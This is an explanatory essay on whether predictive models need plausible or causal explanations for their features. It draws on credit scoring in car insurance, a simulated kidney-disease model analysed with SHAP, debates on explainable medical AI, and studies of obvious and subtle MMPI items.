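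These differences between groups are of little help in predicting whether any one driver will claim. The lowest-scoring tenth made 12 collision claims a year per hundred cars, more than twice as many as the highest-scoring tenth. If the rate fell evenly from 12 to 6 across the ten groups, and nobody claimed twice, the score alone would have an AUROC of about 0.57. A hospital would have little use for such a weak predictor, but an insurer pricing policies for millions of people needs only the averages to be right.

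The association is unlikely to be due to chance. A separate industry database showed a generally similar pattern for the same year. A scoring model the FTC built also predicted the claims of different people in a different period. Earlier studies, including one by the Texas insurance department, had found the same association.

### Race and income

Assuming that premiums follow predicted costs, the FTC estimated that using scores would lower the price for 59% of customers, by a median of 13%, and raise it for 41%, by a median of 16%.

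The increases fell more heavily on some groups. Of the African American customers, 26% had scores in the lowest tenth and only 3% in the highest. For Hispanic customers the figures were 19% and 5%, while white and Asian customers were spread fairly evenly. Controlling for neighbourhood income, age and sex changed this little, moving the median African American customer from the 23rd percentile of scores to the 27th. Scores were also lower in poorer neighbourhoods, but this link was weaker, possibly because the researchers did not know individual customers' incomes.

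Two tests suggest that the scores did not predict claims only by acting as a proxy for race. Lower scores went with higher claims within each racial and ethnic group, although the results for the smaller groups were noisy. When the researchers added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to their models, the scores lost only a little of their predictive power, as the table shows. The drop was largest for theft and similar claims, where the researchers had no good measure of local risk, so race may itself have been a proxy for the amount of car theft in a neighbourhood.

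Using scores raised the average predicted cost by 10% for African American customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers. When the researchers estimated the effect of the scores with models that controlled for race, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC therefore considers the proxy effect small. This answers the objection that scores merely stand in for race, but anyone who objects to African American drivers paying more on average will still object to the full 10% increase.

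The researchers also looked for a scoring model that would narrow the gaps. Their baseline model used 15 of 180 credit variables. They rebuilt it with controls for race, then with only white customers' data, and then with less weight on the variables that differed most between groups. No version narrowed the gaps and still predicted claims well.

### Possible reasons for the link

The most flattering explanation for the scores is a common cause, caution:

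*late payments ← lack of caution → careless driving → claims*

Some research suggests that people who take risks in one part of life tend to take them in others. But much of the evidence linking how people handle money to how they drive comes from separate studies of different people, so it does not show that caution explains the insurers' data.

Another possible explanation is that financial stress makes people less attentive drivers. One result in the FTC's data may favour a temporary cause like this. In the six months after the main study period, the link between scores and claims became much weaker for collision cover and somewhat weaker for property damage. The effect of a lasting trait such as caution should not fade so quickly. However, the link did not weaken for theft and similar losses, and the researchers could not control for other factors in the later period.

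People who are short of money may also be readier to claim for minor damage instead of paying for repairs. If this were the main reason, low-scoring customers should have smaller claims on average, and they did not. This explanation also fits poorly with claims for injury or damage to others, which the injured party usually starts. It could still contribute, because a driver with savings can settle a small accident privately.

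Norma Garcia of the advocacy group Consumers Union, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Consumer group says FTC report proves credit scoring costs minorities* (2007), argued that premiums should reflect the risk of an accident, not how people pay their other bills. Insurers, however, are predicting the cost of claims. If low-scoring drivers had no more accidents than others but claimed for more of them, the scores would accurately predict the cost of claims but not the risk of an accident.

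Low-scoring customers may also drive more, for instance because more people in their household share each car. Insurers find it hard to measure mileage accurately, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

The only explanation they tested was that people with low scores spend less on maintaining their cars. If this were the main reason, scores should matter much less for new cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. For property damage, the ratio between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths was 1.81 for the oldest cars, 1.64 for the middle group and 1.68 for the newest. Maintenance may therefore explain a little of the link, but not most of it. The FTC concluded that it could not tell which explanation, if any, was correct.

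The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected to the scores, arguing that if insurers did not have to show a meaningful connection between a characteristic and the risk of a claim, they could price policies by any characteristic, even hair colour.

### What actuaries and regulators ask for

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* does not require actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, to show that a feature causes claims. It has governed how American actuaries sort people into risk groups since May 2006. Under the standard, actuaries should choose characteristics related to expected outcomes, and a correlation with actual or reasonably anticipated experience is enough to demonstrate the relationship. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Revision of ASOP 12 Risk Classification* (2023) quotes the relevant passages.

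The draft revision in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, open for comment until May 2024, would set a slightly higher standard. An actuary should have a "rational explanation" that the relationship is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary, but still wouldn't have to demonstrate that it is causal. According to the Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), work on the revision continued in 2025, and the Board did not adopt it that year. The draft was still on the Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* list in or after March 2026, although that list also includes drafts of standards the Board has already adopted.

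The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organisation of state regulators, had already defined a rational explanation in its *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) as a plausible account of how a variable relates to real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses. A consumer or other educated layperson should be able to understand the account readily, but it need not prove causation. This is close to a requirement of face validity, with a layperson in place of the expert.

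The NAIC wants such an explanation for two reasons. It can help a regulator defend an approved price to a consumer, a legislator or the press, and it can increase the regulator's confidence that a correlation is not spurious, temporary or limited to one insurer's data. An explanation could make a price more acceptable to the public without being evidence that the model is accurate, or the reverse.

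Insurers objected to a draft of the regulators' paper. *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, argues that the draft would have made regulators require every pricing factor to be causal or intuitive, with no basis in law. The final paper is only guidance and leaves each state's law unchanged. The NAIC (2025) says in a manual that its staff, who review pricing models for states on request, do not recommend accepting or rejecting any particular variable.

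By June 2006, 48 states had regulated the use of credit information in insurance, according to the FTC. Twenty-seven had copied or closely followed a model law that forbids insurers to refuse cover or raise a price solely because of credit information. Hawaii banned its use in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts effectively banned it by regulating prices. New Jersey had once done the same but by then allowed it.

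### How legislators judged the scores

American insurance law generally treats prices as fair if they match expected costs, a principle known as actuarial fairness. Under this principle, it doesn't matter why a score predicts claims. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from debates about credit scoring, and found that policymakers accepted actuarial fairness in general but still wanted to know why the scores predicted claims and whether people with low scores deserved to pay more.

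This led them to ask why scores predict claims and how people get low scores. They objected when the answers implied that insurers were charging people for events that were not their fault. A higher premium can seem deserved if a low score reflects carelessness, but less so if the customer fell behind on bills after losing a job or becoming ill.

Policymakers also objected that a credit score reduces different histories to one number. A payment that is 60 days late looks the same in the record whether the customer forgot the bill or was in hospital. Policymakers tried to distinguish such cases by writing exceptions into the rules. The Society Pages, a sociology website, mentions proposed exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances" such as the death of a spouse or child.

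Better evidence of accuracy could not have settled this dispute, because both sides could agree that bereaved customers with low scores file more claims. Exempting bereaved customers would, if anything, make the predictions slightly worse. Kiviat also describes how, from the 1880s, some states barred life insurers from charging Black customers more than white ones, although Black customers died younger on average.

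However, people do not object to every feature that a driver did not choose. In most places, car insurers could also use age and sex, and Kiviat notes that attempts in the 1970s and 1980s to stop them using sex largely failed. She proposes that predictions cause least controversy when the causal story behind them is morally acceptable and when they group people in line with common ideas of good and bad behaviour. Her evidence comes from public debates, where politicians may prefer moral arguments to other reasons for opposing higher premiums. But ordinary Americans seem to reason similarly. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate* reports a nationally representative survey in which respondents drew strong moral distinctions between types of data, even when told that the data predicted claims.

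### A readable model that makes no intuitive sense

Publishing the scoring formulas would not have answered the legislators' questions. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, whose workings people cannot follow, from nonintuitive models, which rely on relationships that make no sense to people.

The FTC's baseline model calculates a score by multiplying 15 numbers, one for each credit variable. One variable is whether the customer has an open loan from a car maker's finance company. The formula shows how much this loan affects the score, but not why it would predict claims. A neural network that reads X-rays can have the opposite problem. Nobody can follow its calculations, but it may be responding to cloudy lungs, as a radiologist would.

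Most insurers also keep their formulas secret, but secrecy is easier to fix. Some states require insurers to publish their models, although insurers told the FTC that most of them use different models there to protect the ones they use elsewhere.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who are given a description of a model usually judge it by intuition, without acknowledging that they do so. They find this unsatisfactory because people often value machine learning for finding relationships that defy intuition. They recommend asking for an explanation of how the developers built the model, as well as of the model itself. For a credit score, this could include why the insurer chose to predict claims instead of accidents, and what it did to look for a version with smaller racial gaps.

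### Whether requiring an explanation removes bad variables

Insurers can now test thousands of variables, and some will correlate with claims by chance. Requiring an explanation for each variable could help remove these. Suppose an insurer tests 1,050 variables, of which 50 have a lasting link with claims. A statistical test detects 40 of the 50 and wrongly accepts 50 of the other 1,000, so only 40 of the 90 accepted variables (44%) have a lasting link. Reviewers then reject every variable they cannot convincingly explain.

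| Reviewers find an explanation for | Genuine variables kept | Chance findings kept | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of genuine variables, 30% of chance findings | 36 | 15 | 71% |
| 90% of both | 36 | 45 | 44% |

The requirement is therefore useful only if chance correlations are harder to explain than genuine ones. The history of credit scoring suggests that explanations are easy to find, since people proposed at least five for the same correlation, most of which remained untested. The opposite correlation would also have been easy to explain. If low scores had predicted fewer claims, people could have said that drivers who are short of money drive less, or that they avoid claiming in case their premiums rise.

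Even hair colour has a plausible explanation, because grey hair is a sign of age and age predicts accidents. If that explanation is right, hair colour should add nothing once the insurer knows the driver's age, which is easy to check. Similarly, the maintenance explanation implied that credit scores should matter less for new cars. A regulator would learn more by asking for such a prediction and the result of testing it than by accepting a plausible explanation.

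Testing on new data would remove chance findings more reliably. If the insurer repeated its statistical test on a new set of policies, with the same error rates, it would keep 32 of the 40 genuine variables and only two or three of the 50 chance findings. About 93% of the remaining variables would then be genuine. Credit scores have already passed tests of this kind.

A correct explanation of why credit scores predict claims would help show whether the link will last when circumstances change, which repeating the test does not show. If scores predict claims because they reflect mileage, they will become redundant once insurers can measure mileage accurately. If they reflect financial distress, a recession that lowers many careful drivers' scores could change how well the scores predict claims.

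A repeated test also does not address the legislators' objection, and the NAIC's requirement may not either. A regulator could accept a rational explanation for using credit scores, such as that bereavement leads to both missed payments and distracted driving. The legislators who wanted exceptions for bereaved customers saw the same explanation as a reason not to charge those customers more.

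## A simulated kidney disease model and the argument against judging by plausibility

With real data, the causes behind an odd association are usually uncertain. Nobody has established, for example, why credit scores predict insurance claims, or how much intensive care contributed to the low death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. In a simulation, researchers choose the causes, so they can tell which of a model's odd features are faults. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a model that diagnoses kidney disease in hospital patients. It predicted well, but the feature it relied on most was not a cause of the disease. It also made little use of one actual cause and treated another as protective.

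### The simulated patients

Carriero and colleagues generated patients from three causal patterns:

*smoking → high blood pressure → kidney disease*

*age → kidney disease*, with *age → hospital admission ← kidney disease*

*insulin prescription ← diabetes → kidney disease*

The model's features were smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription. It had no information about diabetes, and all the simulated patients were in hospital. The researchers fitted boosted decision trees to 20,000 of these patients and tested them on 100,000 others generated by the same rules. The model had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated. The medical names are labels for abstract variables, so the results are not evidence about real kidney disease.

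### How SHAP divides up a prediction

To find out how the model used its features, the researchers applied SHAP, one of the most common methods of feature attribution. SHAP starts from the gap between one patient's prediction and the average prediction, and divides that gap among the features. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players. The share of feature *i* is

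*φ*ᵢ = average of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)] over all orders of revealing the features

Here *S* is the set of features revealed before *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* have the patient's own values and the others have values from reference patients. Carriero and colleagues used 5,000 reference patients.

Suppose a model uses only whether a patient has an insulin prescription and whether they have high blood pressure. It predicts a risk of 60% for patients with both, 40% for those with only the prescription, 20% for those with only high blood pressure and 10% for those with neither. Among the reference patients, 20% have an insulin prescription and 50% have high blood pressure, and the two are statistically independent, so the average prediction is 22%.

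For a patient with both, revealing insulin first raises the prediction from 22% to 50%, and revealing blood pressure then raises it to 60%. In the other order, blood pressure raises it from 22% to 28%, and insulin then raises it to 60%. Insulin's share is the average of its two increases, 28 and 32 points, which is 30. Blood pressure's share is the average of 10 and 6 points, which is 8. The shares add up to the 38-point gap between 22% and 60%.

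This calculation uses only the model and the reference patients, so its result would be the same whether insulin caused kidney disease, prevented it or had no effect.

### Why the attributions looked wrong

In the simulated model, insulin had the largest influence on the predictions and smoking had the smallest. Older age lowered the predicted risk.

Smoking adds little to the model's predictions because it causes kidney disease only by raising blood pressure, which the model already includes. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have high blood pressure, and that kidney disease affects 20% of people with high blood pressure and 5% of people without it. These numbers are invented, because Carriero and colleagues' article does not list the sizes of the effects. Then 14% of smokers and 9.5% of non-smokers have kidney disease. But the risk is 20% for people with high blood pressure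 and 5% for people without it, whether or not they smoke. Adding smoking to a model that already includes everyone's blood pressure would therefore not improve its predictions, although persuading people not to smoke would prevent some cases.

The result for age comes from collider bias. Suppose kidney disease affects 50 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people. The hospital admits 20 of the younger people with the disease and 50 of the older ones. It also admits 19 younger and 180 older people without kidney disease, because older people have many other reasons to be in hospital. Kidney disease is then present in 51% of younger inpatients (20/39) and 22% of older ones (50/230). Being older doubles the risk in the population, but a model that gave older inpatients the higher risk would be wrong.

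Insulin ranks first because it is a proxy for diabetes. If the model had included diabetes, insulin would probably have lost its importance. Carriero and colleagues warn against using such a model to choose treatments, since taking patients off insulin would not protect their kidneys and would probably harm them.

### How far the simulation's conclusion extends

Carriero and colleagues conclude that good prediction models can contain correlations that run opposite to the causal effect, which makes attributions a poor way to judge face validity. They add that this applies equally to models simple enough to read directly. The simulation proves such models are possible, since one example is enough. The researchers didn't show their attributions to any clinicians, so they didn't test whether attributions mislead reviewers in practice. A kidney specialist would probably recognise insulin as a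 sign of diabetes at once. The age result would be harder to accept, though someone who knew the hospital's admissions might be able to explain it.

The simulation also used the same rules to generate the 100,000 test patients and the 20,000 used for fitting, so the AUROC of 0.80 measures in-domain accuracy. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that the association with age probably would not hold outside hospital. The table continues the invented example and shows how a model that used only age would do in other settings. The second hospital admits 36 older people without kidney disease per 1,000, instead of 180.

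| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 51% | 22% |
| True risk, original hospital | 51% | 22% |
| True risk, second hospital | 51% | 58% |
| True risk, whole population | 5% | 10% |

A reviewer who rejected the model because it relies on age would be wrong at the original hospital and right at the second. The attributions would look much the same at both hospitals, because they describe the model and the patients it learned from. To decide, the reviewer would need to know how each hospital admits patients.

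A model that used diabetes, the true cause, instead of insulin would still need repeated checks. In *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025) describe validation as never finished. They note that SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, may weaken the link between diabetes and kidney failure, which would make diabetes a less useful predictor.

### The Table 2 fallacy

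People were misreading ordinary regressions in a similar way long before SHAP. In medical papers, the first table often describes the participants and the second lists the coefficients of a regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting every coefficient in that second table as the effect of its variable.

Suppose researchers want to measure how blood pressure affects kidney damage. This time, smoking also harms the kidneys directly:

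*blood pressure* = 0.5 × *smoking* + noise

*kidney damage* = 2 × *blood pressure* + 1 × *smoking* + noise

Smoking is a confounder, so the researchers rightly include it in the regression. They obtain a coefficient of 2 for blood pressure, which is its full effect. The coefficient of 1 for smoking is only the part of its effect that does not go through blood pressure. Smoking's full effect is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and to estimate it the researchers would have to leave blood pressure out of the regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the causal diagram program DAGitty, uses a regression of the same form to explain the mistake of reading both coefficients as full effects.

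*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that a confounder's coefficient may also contain collider bias. This may partly explain why smoking looked protective in the British model of death from COVID-19.

No choice of features fixes this for every coefficient at once, because a variable that researchers must include to estimate one effect may distort the estimate of another. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) therefore advise that each effect generally needs its own model. The mistake is still common, according to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates it with records of 2,963,888 births in California.

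A reviewer who checks a prediction model for plausibility can make the same mistake in reverse. They might distrust the kidney model because it gives smoking little weight, but this assumes that the weight should match smoking's causal effect, which it shouldn't when the model also contains blood pressure.

### Judging a model by its results

If a model's weights cannot show whether its features are sound, one response is to ignore the weights and test the model's predictions. The philosopher Alex John London defended this position in 2019. *The Role of Machine Learning in Spine Surgery* quotes his statement of the opposing worry, that powerful machine-learning methods seem incomplete because they are opaque and rest on associations without theory. London concluded that medicine already depends on opaque decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and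 they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. He argued that showing that a method works can matter more than explaining how when knowledge of causes is incomplete.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position because they distrust the available explanations. They think attributions may help developers study a model as a whole, but not help a doctor decide whether to believe a single prediction, because the doctor sees which part of a scan the model used and has to guess why. They recommend thorough internal and external validation instead.

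*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), from researchers in Utrecht, adds that people find it hard to avoid interpreting a model's explanation as causal. Doctors may trust a bad model because its explanation matches their beliefs, or dismiss a good one because its explanation doesn't. The Utrecht researchers want trust to depend on validation and on studies of whether a model improves decisions. The developers of *OASIS +*, a model that predicts death in hospital, would hold models to the same standard as medicines, adopting those that improve patients' outcomes in a trial.

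The strongest objection is that validation covers only the settings people have tested. The comparison with medicines is weakest here, because an aspirin tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while what an insulin prescription indicates about a patient depends on how local doctors prescribe. If doctors begin to treat more diabetic patients with other drugs, the absence of insulin becomes weaker evidence that a patient doesn't have diabetes, even though the model hasn't changed.

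A supporter of validation could reply that each hospital should test the model on its own patients and repeat the test regularly. This would reveal the change in the table above, since the predicted risk for older patients would be far too low. But the hospital would need enough patients with known outcomes, and some patients may come to harm before it has that data. Knowing why a feature predicts the outcome would help the hospital choose better tests. For instance, someone who suspected collider bias would test the kidney model at a hospital with different admission rules.

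Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, recommend both explaining models and testing them, rather than choosing one. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors see. Explanations could let developers discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. However, a developer who followed this advice could discard the kidney model, which is accurate at the hospital it was built for.

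Cinà and colleagues also answer Ghassemi and colleagues' point about individual predictions. They agree that a highlighted area of a scan is ambiguous, but they think an entry in a health record, such as body mass index or blood glucose, has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees which entries mattered can judge whether the prediction is sensible. The kidney model is a counterexample, because age has a clear meaning but its contribution is still misleading to anyone who doesn't know how the hospital selects its patients.

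Even an accurate model helps only if doctors respond to it well. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a less accurate model may do more good if doctors and patients interpret its output better. Comparing models on their predictions alone could then lead us to choose the wrong one. A trial that gives each group of doctors a different model, like the one Cooper and colleagues suggested for pneumonia, would avoid this.

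### Requiring models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts explanations but draws a different conclusion. Rudin argues that a separate explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user cannot tell when. Rudin therefore wants developers to build models that people can understand directly.

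Rudin's main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. If staff mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of completed forms would contain at least one error. A machine-learning algorithm produced a much shorter model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
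- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS also shows how an explanation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simple model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

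Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data consist of meaningful features, the difference in accuracy is often negligible, as it was for the additive model of pneumonia deaths. Reading a model can also improve accuracy by exposing errors in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin's team found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

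Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. Neither rule would require anyone to use a less accurate model.

But a readable model can still contain unreliable features. Readers can see that its predicted risk falls with age, but they still have to decide whether to believe it. For Rudin, interpretability can include constraints based on expert knowledge, such as a requirement that risk never fall as a variable rises. This constraint would do harm if applied to age in the invented hospital. The best model that obeyed it would ignore age and give everyone a risk of 26% (70/269), about half the true risk for younger patients.

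Inspecting a model is most useful when the problem is something people can name. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". This is plausible for a printed word, but less plausible for the subtler differences between hospitals, which another network could detect in most parts of the image.

### The dispute in psychiatry

Requiring causal knowledge goes further than requiring transparency. Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, write that models which fail to capture causal relationships "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worst". They want psychiatrists to choose treatments for individual patients, and an ordinary risk estimate doesn't show which treatment would help. If a patient has an 80% risk of gaining weight on an antipsychotic drug, the psychiatrist still doesn't know whether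 to recommend exercise or change the drug.

They also argue that validation cannot fill this gap. Yellow fingers may predict lung cancer in every population because smoking causes both, but cleaning them would not prevent cancer. This is a good argument against choosing treatments from associations. In making it, they also concede that a non-causal feature may be a stable predictor, which is all someone would need to decide whom to screen for cancer.

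Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) replied that such models can guide care without identifying causes, by showing who most needs a treatment that already works on average. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the chance that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Clinicians can offer people at high risk a fuller assessment, more frequent visits, or help with drug use or unstable housing.

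Whether this works depends on how benefit varies with risk. Suppose a clinic can offer extra support to one of two groups of 100 patients, one with a 40% risk of relapse and the other with an 8% risk. If the support prevents a quarter of all relapses, it prevents 10 in the high-risk group and 2 in the low-risk group, whatever features the model used. But suppose it prevents only the relapses that follow a missed prescription, and these account for 4 of the 40 relapses in the high-risk group and 6 of the 8 in the low-risk group. Choosing the group with the higher risk would then prevent fewer relapses.

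Krishnadas and colleagues responded in April 2026 that identifying high-risk patients is not precision psychiatry, because it helps clinicians decide how urgently to act but not what to do. They also repeated the warning from the asthma case. If the riskiest patients in the data received crisis support or lithium, a model might rate similar patients as low-risk and lead a clinic to withhold that help. Still, they accepted that non-causal models can help with triage if nobody presents them as tools for choosing treatments. The original claim that such models are futile was therefore too broad.

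Seyedsalehi and colleagues agree that comparing treatments requires causal methods. For other uses, they want developers to state which risk a model predicts, such as the risk under current care or without treatment. A prediction of risk under current care applies only where patients receive similar care. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, a 2026 report from a study group, likewise accepts pure risk prediction for triage but warns that it can fail once treatment changes.

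The causal alternative also has a serious weakness, because estimating a treatment's effect from ordinary records requires data on every confounder, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. Krishnadas and colleagues acknowledge that psychiatric records usually don't meet this requirement, since things like trauma or a patient's insight into the illness are measured poorly or not at all. They propose drawing on randomised trials and accepting approximate estimates. Two of them were also on the team that published *Antipsychotic-induced weight gain in psychosis* (Leighton, Leong and colleagues, March 2026), a feasibility study of a causal model.

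Even a model of this kind can include features that don't cause the outcome. Predicting how a blood pressure drug would affect a patient's kidneys requires a sound estimate of the drug's effect, but the model could still use an insulin prescription to identify patients who probably have diabetes and so start from a higher risk. Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation usually hold for at most one variable in a model, such as the treatment.

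### Explanations invented afterwards

A rule that every feature must have a causal explanation is only as reliable as the explanations. Collider bias explains why older age was associated with lower risk in the simulation, and we know this explanation is correct because Carriero and colleagues built the bias in. The developer of a real model could offer the same explanation for any feature with the wrong sign, even if a coding error had produced that sign. A clinician could also easily think of a biological reason why insulin might damage the kidneys, but in the simulation that reason would be false.

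To make such explanations more useful, Loftus (2024) proposes in *Position* that people who use predictive models state their causal assumptions openly, since they often draw causal conclusions anyway. A stated causal model includes more claims than a predictive one, so others have more chances to prove it wrong. If an experiment changes a supposed cause and the outcome stays the same, the causal model is wrong, though the predictive model may be as accurate as before.

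The explanation for the age result implies claims of this kind. If admission created the association, older age should raise the risk among people recruited from the general population. If a coding error had instead swapped the labels for older and younger patients, correcting them would reverse the association in the hospital's own records. A developer who wrote down the first prediction before collecting the new data would offer evidence for the explanation, and a reviewer could reject the explanation if the prediction failed.

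## Tests of whether plausibility separates good predictors from bad

People who judge a model by its features assume that plausible features predict better, or more reliably, than implausible ones. Psychologists have tested this assumption on questionnaire items, and statisticians have tested it on the signs of regression coefficients. In more recent experiments, researchers gave people a flawed model and measured whether they noticed the flaw.

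### Questionnaire items chosen without regard to meaning

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a questionnaire with 566 statements that people mark as true or false. Around 1940, its developers built the main scales by comparing psychiatric patients with people who were not patients. They kept the statements that the two groups answered differently, even if those statements did not look relevant to the disorder.

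The psychologist Paul Meehl defended this method in 1945. *The Predictive Validity of Face-Valid and Subtle MMPI Pd Scale Items* (Worthington, 1983) reports his argument that psychologists should keep an item only if it separates the groups, and that they need not assume people describe themselves accurately. If patients claimed to sleep well more often than other people did, the claim would be evidence of illness even if it were false. Meehl also objected that tests built on intuition are easy to distort.

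Psychologists call an item "obvious" if people can see what it has to do with the trait, and "subtle" if they cannot. On some subtle items, most healthy people give the answer that is scored as a sign of illness. If 60% of healthy people and 75% of patients mark a subtle statement as true, that answer is 1.25 times as common among patients, so it raises the odds of illness by a quarter. If 10% of healthy people and 40% of patients mark an obvious statement as true, that answer quadruples the odds. An answer that more than half of healthy people give cannot be twice as common among patients, so it is never strong evidence of illness by itself.

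### How the two kinds of item performed

Worthington describes a 1965 study in which Duff asked experienced psychology graduate students to match MMPI statements to their scales, and classed the statements they matched badly as subtle. Over 90% of the obvious statements separated hospitalised patients from other people, but only 40% of the most subtle ones did. Worthington also cites Goldberg and Slovic, who concluded in 1967 that only items with very strong face validity still worked when tested on new people.

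Chance probably explains part of this. Developers who test hundreds of statements will keep some that separated the original groups by luck. In the example of the insurer with 1,050 variables, asking for explanations helped only if chance findings were harder to explain than genuine ones. Duff's result suggests that they were harder to explain in the MMPI. However, psychologists needed new data to find this out, and the same data would have let them keep the 40% of subtle items that worked.

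In 1973, Ashton and Goldberg compared personality tests built on data with tests built on intuition. Psychology graduate students and complete novices wrote their own scales for sociability, achievement and dominance. The established tests were the California Psychological Inventory, whose developers had selected items by their empirical results, and the Personality Research Form, which was based on theory. The researchers checked each test against ratings by people's peers. The average graduate student's scale did as well as the California inventory, and so did those of the most skilled novices. The Personality Research Form and the best graduate students' scales did better. If the researchers identified the best scales by their results, the comparison overstates how good those scales were, but this doesn't affect the finding for the average graduate student's scale.

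Gynther, Burkhart and Hovanitz (1979), in *Do face-valid items have more predictive validity than subtle items?*, later tested whether subtle items add anything to obvious ones. They used ratings from Christian, Burkhart and Gynther's *Subtle-obvious ratings of MMPI items* (1978), in which 138 undergraduates rated every MMPI item on a five-point scale from subtle to obvious. The raters were very consistent when the same item appeared twice. Gynther and his colleagues divided the MMPI's Pd scale, which measures a tendency to act on antisocial impulses, into obvious, neutral and subtle items. They gave the scale to 210 students, along with a questionnaire about how often the students had broken rules, for example by speeding or selling drugs. The obvious items predicted rule-breaking best. The subtle items made a smaller contribution of their own, and the neutral ones added nothing.

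Worthington repeated the study with 150 male students in three groups of 50. All answered the rule-breaking questionnaire honestly and anonymously. On the MMPI, one group answered honestly, one tried to make a very good impression, and one tried to make a very bad impression. The table gives the correlations with reported rule-breaking.

| Items | Gynther and colleagues, men | Worthington, honest answers | Worthington, good impression | Worthington, bad impression |
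|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Subtle | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | – | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Neither 0.19 nor 0.12 differs significantly from zero, so Worthington did not replicate the earlier result. But the new results don't contradict it either, because with only 50 people in each group, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.45.

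The criterion also favours the obvious items, because students who admit to breaking rules on one questionnaire will probably admit to similar things on another, whatever they have actually done. Police records or reports from friends would have been a fairer test.

### Whether subtle items resist faking

Obvious items are easy to manipulate. Worthington's students gave the answer that counts towards the trait on an average of 5.1 of the 19 obvious items when they were honest, 1.8 when they tried to look good and 16.2 when they tried to look bad. On the 12 subtle items, the averages were 5.2, 6.0 and 6.4. Trying to look good slightly raised the subtle score, as Wales and Seeman had found with hospitalised patients in 1969. People who want to look healthy tend to choose the answers that most healthy people give, and on some subtle items those answers count towards illness. Wales and Seeman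 concluded that these answers probably indicate good adjustment and that the MMPI scores them the wrong way round.

This seems to support Meehl's argument that intuitive tests are too easy to distort. The teachers in Popham's example also learned what their assessors wanted and produced portfolios to match. But an item that is hard to fake is useful only if it also predicts something. Among the students who tried to look good, the obvious items had the highest correlation in the table, and the subtle items had a negative correlation that was not significant. Worthington had predicted the reverse. Wrobel and Lachar had reported in 1982 that obvious items predicted better even for defensive people, although those people may also have been less than frank on the symptom checklist used as the criterion.

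Another weakness of obvious items is that many describe general distress, so they appear on the scales for several disorders and do little to distinguish one disorder from another.

The evidence for subtle items remained thin. Scott, Schlottmann and Brunetti, in *Treatment Correlates of the MMPI Subtle and Obvious Scores*, found that several subtle scores improved predictions about the process and outcome of therapy, but they studied only 25 clients and 22 therapists. Hollrah, Schlottmann and colleagues (1995), in *Validity of the MMPI Subtle Items*, reviewed the research and found conflicting results, flawed methods and no strong support for the subtle items, but thought it too early to remove them from the test. Plausibility thus helped identify which items worked on average, but it was a poor reason to discard an item that had passed a test on new people.

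### Dropping predictors with an unexpected sign

Expert knowledge may also help a developer who has data on only a few patients. *Prognostic modelling with logistic regression analysis* (Steyerberg and colleagues, 2000) compared ways of predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack from small datasets. One used outside knowledge of whether each predictor should raise or lower the risk. A simple way to apply such knowledge is to drop any predictor whose coefficient has the unexpected sign.

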